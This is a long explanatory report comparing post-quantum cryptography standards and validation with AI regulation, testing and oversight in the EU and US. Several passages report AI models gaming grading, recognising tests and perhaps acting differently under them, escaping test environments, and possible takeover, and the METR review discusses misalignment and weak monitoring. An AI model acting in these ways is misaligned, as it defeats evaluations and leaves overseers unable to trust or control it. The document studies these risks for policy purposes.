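Legislators often use training computation as a proxy for danger. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26. Developers can count operations, but as training methods improve, a model below the threshold may become as capable as an older one above it. NIST's grouping of RSA keys by bits of strength had a similar weakness.

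### How the EU's high-risk deadlines slipped

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Providers must manage risks, check their training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security. Under the original law, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products.

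European standards bodies were supposed to turn these general duties into technical instructions. The Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, which write standards for much of European industry, for a "harmonised standard". Once the EU lists it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard has met the legal requirements it covers. A provider may comply another way, but then has to show that its method is good enough.

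In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by its research service that covers events to October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies shortened their procedures, for example by letting delayed drafts skip a final vote. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers how a company manages quality and does not set accuracy requirements for products such as CV sorters. The other standards were still in development.

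A standard for human oversight is harder to write than the specification of ML-KEM, partly because it has to suit both a loan officer and a surgeon, and the experts who write it have to agree on what effective oversight means.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties until six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, with a latest possible date for each group. The Council and Parliament rejected this mechanism and chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the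 first duties would have applied.

In cryptography, US officials mostly set deadlines after the standards were finished. The 2035 goal came before the standards, but NIST proposed dates for particular algorithms only once the standards were final, and later changes have tightened the schedule.

A finished standard does not guarantee that a deadline will hold. SHA-2 had been available for more than eight years when NIST postponed its ban on SHA-1 signatures. But NIST knew exactly what it wanted people to adopt, whereas the EU had no finished standards to offer.

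### Arguments over the postponement

The Parliament and Council attribute the delay to the standards and the national authorities that would supervise providers, both of which were late. They argue that keeping the original date would have raised costs by more than could be justified. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time.

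The history of post-quantum cryptography supports this argument. If NIST had required agencies to replace RSA signatures by the end of 2021, some might have chosen Rainbow, a finalist at the time, and then had to replace it after the attack of February 2022. Companies that must comply before a standard exists also risk paying twice, first to follow their own interpretation of the law and then to follow the official one.

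Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment left this problem in place, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". Civil-society groups objected to the wider package of digital reforms for weakening people's rights. The delay leaves people, such as a job applicant rejected by a faulty CV sorter in 2027, without the Act's protections for 16 more months.

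The delay may also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system by then, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Moving the date therefore gives providers 16 more months to launch exempt systems. Only systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption on a fixed date, in August 2030, so some providers of other systems have a reason to leave an old design alone.

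NIST's 2035 date ends approval of the old algorithms in both new and existing federal systems. The EU's dates for high-risk AI systems only set when new designs must start to comply, and do not require providers to retire old ones.

Fixed dates could fail again if the remaining standards are late. The Commission's conditional plan would have avoided that, but it would have given the people drafting the standards some control over when the law applied, and many of them work for companies that the law will bind. Setting a latest possible date limits this risk, but the duties may then take effect before the standards are ready.

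### Duties that bind AI developers now

Since 2 August 2025, EU law has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. These duties include documenting the models and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

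No harmonised standards exist for these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Instead, the Commission points providers to a code of practice that independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from companies, researchers and civil-society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

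The code is weaker than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance. It also lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Still, it allowed the EU to begin applying duties to the most capable models before any formal standard was ready. This was easier than applying duties to high-risk systems, because few companies develop the most capable models and most of them already tested their models. A small company that sells a high-risk system, such as exam-scoring software, may have no comparable procedures.

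In the United States, states impose the main binding duties on AI developers. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also describe how they use national and international standards, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

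SB 53 could help spread NIST's voluntary guidance because it requires developers to explain publicly how they take such standards into account. But it sets no level of risk above which a company may not release a model, so a developer that publishes a weak framework and follows it can still comply.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Hochul, legislators agreed to amendments that rely on disclosure instead, as SB 53 does.

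Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws. A budget bill in summer 2025 included a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it, as K-12 Dive reported. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) later proposed a national policy framework that would have Congress replace many of these laws with federal rules, but Congress had not enacted it by July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless Congress or a court intervenes.

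| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose model duties | Model providers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign | Voluntary |
| EU high-risk duties, stand-alone uses | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties, regulated products | Providers and deployers | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
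| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 |

### Self-regulation in Washington

In June 2026 the White House set dates for cryptography but avoided them for AI. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". The government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft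 in May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the AI order cannot be interpreted as making early access a licensing requirement. Twenty days later, Trump signed the cryptography order, which set deadlines of 2030 and 2031. That order mainly directs federal agencies to move their own systems to standards NIST had already finished. A comparable AI order would have had to regulate how private companies build and release their main products, and there was no finished NIST safety standard for it to cite.

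Some observers nevertheless saw the June AI order as a move towards oversight. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) contrasted it with the relatively free hand the administration had at first given AI companies. In January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government.

By the autumn the administration was openly favouring self-regulation. On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

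1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

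The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of governments later turning the measures into law. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and press accounts mention no deadline for companies to put the four layers in place. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Asked about regulation that day, he spoke of "tremendous self-regulation" and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

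Even those involved reacted differently. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The third layer is the most useful to a future regulator, because outside evaluators could produce a record of which controls work. Without a deadline or a common test, though, it will be hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

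### The difference in speed

NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for algorithms to the first standards, and it gives users 11 more years before it disallows the old algorithms. AI developers replace their leading models within months. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's call to first post-quantum standards | December 2016 to August 2024 | 7 years 8 months |
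| First standards to end of old algorithms | August 2024 to end of 2035 | 11 years 4 months |
| EU request to first harmonised AI standard | May 2023 to October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Drafting of the EU code of practice | September 2024 to July 2025 | About 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | June to November 2026 | 5 months |

A developer that releases a new model every five months would release about 45 in the 19 years from NIST's call to 2035, and three during the EU's 16-month postponement. Some AI standards, such as a duty to report incidents, can stay the same from one model to the next. A list of dangerous prompts or a limit on training computation will need updating much sooner.

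Some researchers think there is little time for slow procedures. *Forbes Australia* reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores, so they learn to game the grading instead of helping people. If he is right, a standard on NIST's timetable would arrive far too late, and a model might also learn to game the test used to enforce it.

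Others expect change to take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They expect familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access to keep AI systems under control. Their argument about adoption is less reassuring for dangers that arise inside a developer's laboratory, such as models breaking out of test environments, as happened in 2026, because those dangers do not depend on other organisations adopting the technology.

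The combined forecast from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The answers predate the advances of the past three years, and they concern ability rather than danger.

### Mosca's inequality for AI

An AI version of Mosca's inequality needs an extra term, because most of the standards do not exist yet. Let d be the years needed to write a standard, a the years for organisations to adopt it, and h the years until AI systems can cause the harm it should prevent. The standard will be late if

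d + a > h.

The EU's record gives two rough values for the left side. The time from the request for high-risk standards to the new date for stand-alone systems is 55 months, or about 4.6 years. The time from the first meeting on the code of practice to the start of enforcement in August 2026 is 22 months, or about 1.8 years. If h is three years, a standard begun now will be about a year and a half late at the first pace and a little over a year early at the second. Both figures exclude the years that legislators spent on the AI Act itself.

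Open-weight models need one more term. In Mosca's original, old data remains a problem because an attacker may have kept a copy. People also keep copies of open-weight models released before a safeguard became standard. If those copies stay useful for r years, the condition becomes

d + a + r > h.

The comparison is imperfect because a CRQC would make recorded encrypted data fully readable, while better tools and further training make an old model only somewhat more capable. For hosted models, r can be close to zero because the developer can withdraw them.

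Of these terms, a is the easiest to estimate. It can be as short as three months when a law, such as SB 53, mostly requires large companies to publish what they already do. There is little basis for estimating d for a standard that would limit a model's dangerous aims, because nobody has written one. Estimates of r vary with the model and its use.

The largest disagreement is about h. Experts also disagree about when a CRQC will arrive, but they can estimate how many qubits it needs and compare that number with existing machines. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how close a model is to being able to take control from people. The value of h also differs between harms. It is already zero for escapes from test environments, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all reported. Christiano's warning implies a few years for a takeover, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one is likely at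 all.

Leading AI developers can postpone a threat by delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, whereas organisations migrating their cryptography usually have no control over when a quantum computer arrives. A regulator could use that control by tying a duty to an event instead of a calendar date, for example by requiring tested containment before a developer gives a new model access to the internet. Such a rule would take effect sooner if AI advanced faster. It would still need a standard for containment, and developers would have an incentive to report that their models had not yet reached the threshold that triggers the duty.

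## How compliance is tested in cryptography and in AI

Before a US agency relies on an encryption product, an accredited laboratory must test it and NIST must review the results. The process is slow and misses some serious faults, but every vendor faces the same published requirements. AI developers mostly test their own models, and outsiders see what each developer agrees to show them.

### From test inputs to a certificate

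NIST divides compliance testing between two programmes. The Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program checks that an algorithm is implemented correctly. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, covers the whole module, meaning the software library, chip or device that runs the algorithms and holds the keys.

Algorithms go through known-answer tests, in which the tester supplies an input and already knows the correct output. ML-KEM normally uses fresh random numbers for every key, so two correct programs would produce different keys. The tester therefore supplies the random numbers too, as two 32-byte seeds from which every correct program produces the same pair of keys. The tester then supplies a public key and another 32 bytes, and checks the resulting ciphertext and shared secret. To test decryption, the tester includes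 some deliberately damaged ciphertexts, because FIPS 203 specifies exactly what a program must return for them.

A NIST server automatically generates the test inputs and checks the answers. In one report, NIST counted nearly 1 million inputs and 1,598 validated implementations, with 170 validations for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Known-answer tests reveal nothing about the random numbers a product will use in service. The vendor therefore also has to describe its source of randomness and submit samples from it. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, puts both checks before the validation of the module itself, which NIST's *Modules In Process* describes in these steps:

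1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory tests the module against FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic modules. Among other things, it checks that the module tests itself when it starts, erases keys properly and stops encrypting after an error.
3. The laboratory sends the results to the CMVP with a signed letter recommending validation, and NIST collects a fee.
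4. CMVP reviewers send back comments, which the laboratory answers, sometimes after further tests.
5. After a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes it.

In NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026), the US and Canadian authorities validate the "testing results" of the listed modules but do not promise that the modules are secure.

Vendors seek validation because federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive unclassified data. NIST says agencies should treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Companies that sell cloud services to the government face the same requirement through FedRAMP, the programme that approves those services.

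One validation can serve several companies. Geomys maintains the cryptographic module of the Go programming language. NIST (2026) first validated the module on 27 April, for algorithms that include both ML-KEM and RSA. Six weeks later, on 10 June, Cisco received a certificate for its own module, which is based on Geomys's.

### How long vendors wait

Lawlor estimated that laboratory testing takes two to four months and the whole process about a year. Modules spend much of that time waiting for NIST. In September 2025 the CMVP had 236 modules in process and, by Lawlor's estimate, about 15 people to handle them.

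NIST had already tried to shorten the queue by reviewing modules less rigorously. In June 2024 it began issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five because of the lighter review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains. Lawlor found that this did little to cut waiting times. In October 2025 the CMVP told laboratories that it would review some simpler modules in less depth, and it aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

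In July 2026 FedRAMP (2026) still described a big backlog, with 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratories. By 24 November the position had improved, with 182 modules on NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). Only 12 were waiting for a review to start, eight of them for less than a month. The other four, all from the memory maker SK hynix, had waited since 2025, but the backlog may not be the reason, as NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid.

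A module can wait months for its certificate even after NIST starts reviewing it. According to *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from the certificate-tracking site sec-certs, the first Go module was in NIST's queue by 20 May 2025, about 11 months before it received its certificate. A later version reached a reviewer in 80 days, but NIST and the laboratory were still exchanging comments on it more than three months after that. A vendor with a finished post-quantum module should probably allow at least six months for NIST's part alone, a substantial share of the time left before the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031.

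The queue has also weakened the requirement to use validated modules. Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a "historical" list in September 2026, before many replacements had passed validation. FedRAMP told cloud vendors to choose between a new module that NIST had not yet approved and an old one whose certificate had lapsed, and to record either choice as a risk. NIST hopes to speed up validation by automating more of it, and *NIST Seeks Feedback on Plans to Automate Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Rivers, 2026) reported in January that the agency was asking for public comments.

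### Hybrids and the French cut-off

Under the final version of IR 8547, hybrid key exchange can also go through FIPS 140 testing. The laboratory can use known answers to test ML-KEM and the step that derives the working key.

SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) on 19 May 2026. The module includes hybrids of ML-KEM and elliptic curves. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026), the company predicted that it would have a certificate before the end of the year. On 24 November the CMVP was still dealing with comments on the module.

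NIST continues to certify modules that offer only the old algorithms, but France plans to stop. Samih Souissi, chief of staff at the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, said in June 2026 that from 2027 the agency would no longer certify security products without quantum-resistant encryption (Marchandon, *France to stop certifying products without quantum-safe encryption*). French government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure need ANSSI-approved products, so vendors without PQC would lose those customers.

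ANSSI's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* is more cautious than the press reports, stating that the agency "aims to set up PQC obligations for qualification, starting from 2027". Qualification is a stronger endorsement than certification because it also recommends a product for government use. In 2023 ANSSI spoke of refusing approval only to certain types of product that claim long-term security. The cut-off may therefore cover fewer products than reported, or take effect in stages.

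Vendors have little time in either case. *France's ANSSI Will Block PQC-Free Products From Certification Starting 2027* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the usual qualification time at 12 to 18 months, so a vendor that started when Souissi spoke might not finish until the end of 2027. Some vendors have already completed the first stage. ANSSI has certified products from Thales and Samsung that use lattice-based algorithms, after the laboratory CEA-Leti evaluated them.

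### What a certificate leaves out

Validation of a cryptographic module can leave a lot out. The certificate for Cisco's Go module, reproduced in sec-certs' *Cisco Go Cryptographic Module based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module* (2026), applies only when the module runs in its approved mode. It gives "no assurance of the minimum strength" of the keys the module generates. The certificate lists "N/A" for "non-invasive security", which concerns attackers who measure a device's timing, power use or radio emissions.

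Post-quantum software has had timing leaks. Researchers reported in 2023 and 2024 that several implementations of Kyber, including its designers' reference code, used a division instruction that on certain processors took longer for some secret values than for others. By timing the program on small ARM chips, they recovered private keys within minutes or hours. The programs still produced the right outputs, so known-answer tests would not have revealed the fault.

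Certified products have also generated weak keys. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon chips, some of them in products with FIPS 140-2 certificates, generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made many of the keys breakable. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chips.

A correct and leak-free module can still be useless in a badly written application. A developer might store the key in a public file, or encrypt a connection without checking who is at the other end. Testing against a standard also can't reveal a fault in the standard itself. For example, a module could pass by correctly implementing Dual_EC_DRBG, a standardized random number generator with a flawed design.

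Certification can delay repairs. A certificate covers a specific version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a bug may have to choose between shipping the fix without certification and leaving customers with a certified version that has a known flaw.

### Why AI models are harder to test

A tester who supplies ML-KEM's random numbers knows the one correct output. A tester can often also fix the random numbers a language model uses to choose its words, but this produces only one of the many answers the model might have given, and there is usually no single right answer to compare it with. Someone has to judge whether the answer was safe, and most safeguards have no agreed definition of what counts as breaking them.

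AI models are also harder to test because their inputs vary more. ML-KEM accepts byte strings of fixed lengths and treats nearly all of them the same way. An AI model accepts text in any language, along with images, files and web pages, and an agent's later inputs depend on what it did earlier. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Welsh, or after 50 messages of harmless conversation.

AI tests also become less reliable once their questions are on the web, because the questions can end up in training data. Experts have to write many of these questions by hand, whereas NIST's server can generate new inputs for ML-KEM on demand, and earlier inputs don't help a program pass. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match those in a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading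 models showed little difference.

NIST opened its AI Technology Evaluation in July. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on exclusive data. Hidden questions stop a model from memorising the answers, but they don't stop it from noticing that it is being tested.

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mixture of test transcripts and records of ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human participants. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its behaviour, but if it does, good results may show only how it behaves during tests. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, with software that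 reduced its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a laboratory test. ML-KEM code can't detect a test unless a programmer has written it to do so, and a reviewer could find the extra code.

### The rule of three

Even when none of these problems arises, testers need a great many trials to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs n to be large enough that a model with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

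(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

For small p, this gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact answer is 29,956 trials, or about 30,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure | Failures a day at that rate, with a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
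| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 1 |

If the model fails once, the tester needs about 47,400 trials in all, instead of about 30,000, to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. People who spend five minutes judging each trial would need 2,500 hours for 30,000 trials. An AI judge is faster, but its own error rate may be well above 1 in 10,000.

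The result also holds only for the kinds of input in the sample. Running 300 prompts 100 times each gives 30,000 trials but covers only 300 prompts. If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, a test with no failures shows only that fewer than about 1 in 100 prompts cause them.

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 prompts, an attacker whose program makes 10,000 independent attempts with random prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A skilled attacker needs far fewer attempts, because they look for the model's weak spots instead of choosing prompts at random.

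In cryptography too, a thousand correct answers to random inputs show only that a program's error rate is probably below 0.3%. Engineers have more confidence than that because the program is short, applies the same steps to almost every input and can be inspected. They can also calculate some failure rates that are too low to measure. With ML-KEM-768, for example, two honest parties end up with different secrets about once in 2^165 exchanges. Nobody knows how to calculate a comparable figure from a language model's parameters, so AI testers have to rely much more on sampling.

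### The government's classified tests

The US government's main plan for testing advanced AI models comes from Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above the threshold.

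The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the White House order, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of early access, and the two jointly choose which "trusted partners" receive the model next. These partners could include operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

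Thirty days is enough for a good deal of testing, but not for strong statistical claims about long tasks. If each trial takes an hour, testers would have to run about 42 at once, continuously, to complete 30,000 in that time. Even with enough trials, the benchmarks measure how well a model can hack, not whether it will do so without instructions.

On 3 August the White House announced that its AI framework was complete, but it would not describe the contents (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day officials went over the framework with companies but did not let attendees scan or photograph it, and they had no plans to publish it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered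 and whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

The public's knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. Sources told Axios that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that it explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted. The final copy also had no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. The breach at Hugging Face in July was such an incident.

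The government also has access to models through agreements the Commerce Department signed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful ones. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

### Reviewers inside the companies

On 20 October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside assessment so far. It reviewed the argument in an Anthropic risk report that, as of July 2026, the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

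METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A FIPS 140-3 certificate normally lasts five years, because the module it covers stays the same. METR's conclusion could expire much sooner. If limited ability is the main reason a model is safe, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and reviewers have to assess safety again.

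The review also shows why access to unpublished evidence matters. Anthropic let METR see examples omitted from the public report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some reviewers work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

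METR and the other AI assessors have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they can order it to change its practices, whereas AI assessors depend on agreements with the companies they assess. Cryptographic laboratories have a similar weakness, since vendors choose and pay them. But NIST accredits the laboratories and checks every report before it issues a certificate, and no public body does this for AI assessors.

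Embedded reviewers can at least examine a model during its development. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares this to chip manufacturing, where engineers measure a wafer after each step because a test of the finished chip shows only that something went wrong. Taylor set up the US government's AI safety centre at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He thinks the centre's main mistake was not having its evaluators work alongside the developers, though it lacked the money and access to do so.

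### Which parts should be secret

Cryptographers can keep only the key secret and publish everything else, including the methods for testing a product. A program that gives the right answer to every possible test of ML-KEM is a correct implementation, so developers cannot cheat by preparing for the tests.

A developer can cheat on a published AI test by training a model to refuse the exact requests in the test without making it refuse similar ones. Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves because they contain or ask for details that would help someone build a weapon.

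There are further reasons to classify hacking tests. A realistic test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods the NSA uses against foreign targets. A company that knew the tasks and the threshold could also train its model to score just below that threshold and avoid the government's attention.

Taylor wants NIST's centre to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, beginning with biological threats, child safety and the labelling of synthetic media. Federal agencies could then ask vendors to show which limits they had checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. His model is FIPS 140, because government purchasing created the market for validated modules. He answers the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade by saying that cryptography "settled this decades ago".

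Cryptographers settled the question of whether to publish algorithms, which remain secure when attackers study them. This precedent doesn't settle whether to publish AI tests, because many lose their value when developers study them. It better supports publishing the methods and results of an evaluation, which other people need to find mistakes in it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that in the classified tests, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would keep the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST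 to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since none exist.

NIST, too, both writes cryptographic standards and decides which modules pass. This causes less trouble because the standards are public, private laboratories do the testing, and anyone who doubts a result can run the same tests. The NSA's benchmarks have none of these protections, and its part in Dual_EC_DRBG gives people reason to want them. The proposed assessors would help, though they would not be fully independent of the government. One of the four the Federation names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does much of its work for the NSA.

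The case for secrecy covers test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not the framework's rules. Publishing how long the government may keep a model, or how companies become trusted partners, would not make the tests easier to cheat on. Keeping such rules private mainly helps the firms that have seen them. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has called for publication, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

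An agency could publish the rules, the testing method and the known error rates, and keep only the current questions secret. Before testing began, it could also publish a separate hash of each question. Once it had retired the questions and released the harmless ones, anyone could recompute their hashes and confirm that nobody had changed them to favour a company, while the other questions stayed classified. The agency would still have to keep paying experts to write new questions, and a model that detected the test could behave well during it and differently afterwards.

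## How vendors and agencies have adopted post-quantum cryptography

By June 2026, more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network used post-quantum key establishment, while researchers looking for post-quantum certificates on public websites found none. A few companies switched on the new key establishment in browsers, servers and software libraries, and most users and website owners received it through ordinary updates. Nobody can yet deploy post-quantum signatures this way, and many government, industrial and payment systems are behind on both.

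### What the adoption figures count

Cloudflare relays traffic for nearly 20% of all websites. A browser connects to one of Cloudflare's servers, which fetches anything it has not stored from the website's own machine, called the origin server. Two-thirds of the connections between browsers and Cloudflare use post-quantum cryptography, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). That figure does not cover connections between Cloudflare and origin servers. The share was about 2% in early 2024 and passed 50% in October 2025, and Cloudflare (2026) put it at over 65% in April 2026.

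Cloudflare has enabled post-quantum key establishment on every domain it serves, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. Its figure for post-quantum encryption therefore mainly shows how many requests come from up-to-date browsers, and people who browse more count for more because they make more requests.

Fewer origin servers support post-quantum key establishment. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, in *Automatic Key Exchange*, report that 12.8% of those behind Cloudflare did by September 2026, up from 0.5% in 2023. A password sent to a bank through Cloudflare can therefore be safe from "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks until it reaches Cloudflare, but exposed to them between Cloudflare and the bank.

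Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis*, measured adoption by website instead of by traffic. On 13 June he tried to connect to the million most popular sites. Of the 819,002 that responded, 358,115, or about 44%, connected using a post-quantum key-establishment method. The share was 55% among the roughly 647,000 sites for which he recorded a key-establishment method.

Email is much further behind. In January 2026, only about 0.26% of the mail servers for the top million domains supported post-quantum key establishment, although that list ranks websites and may not represent email well.

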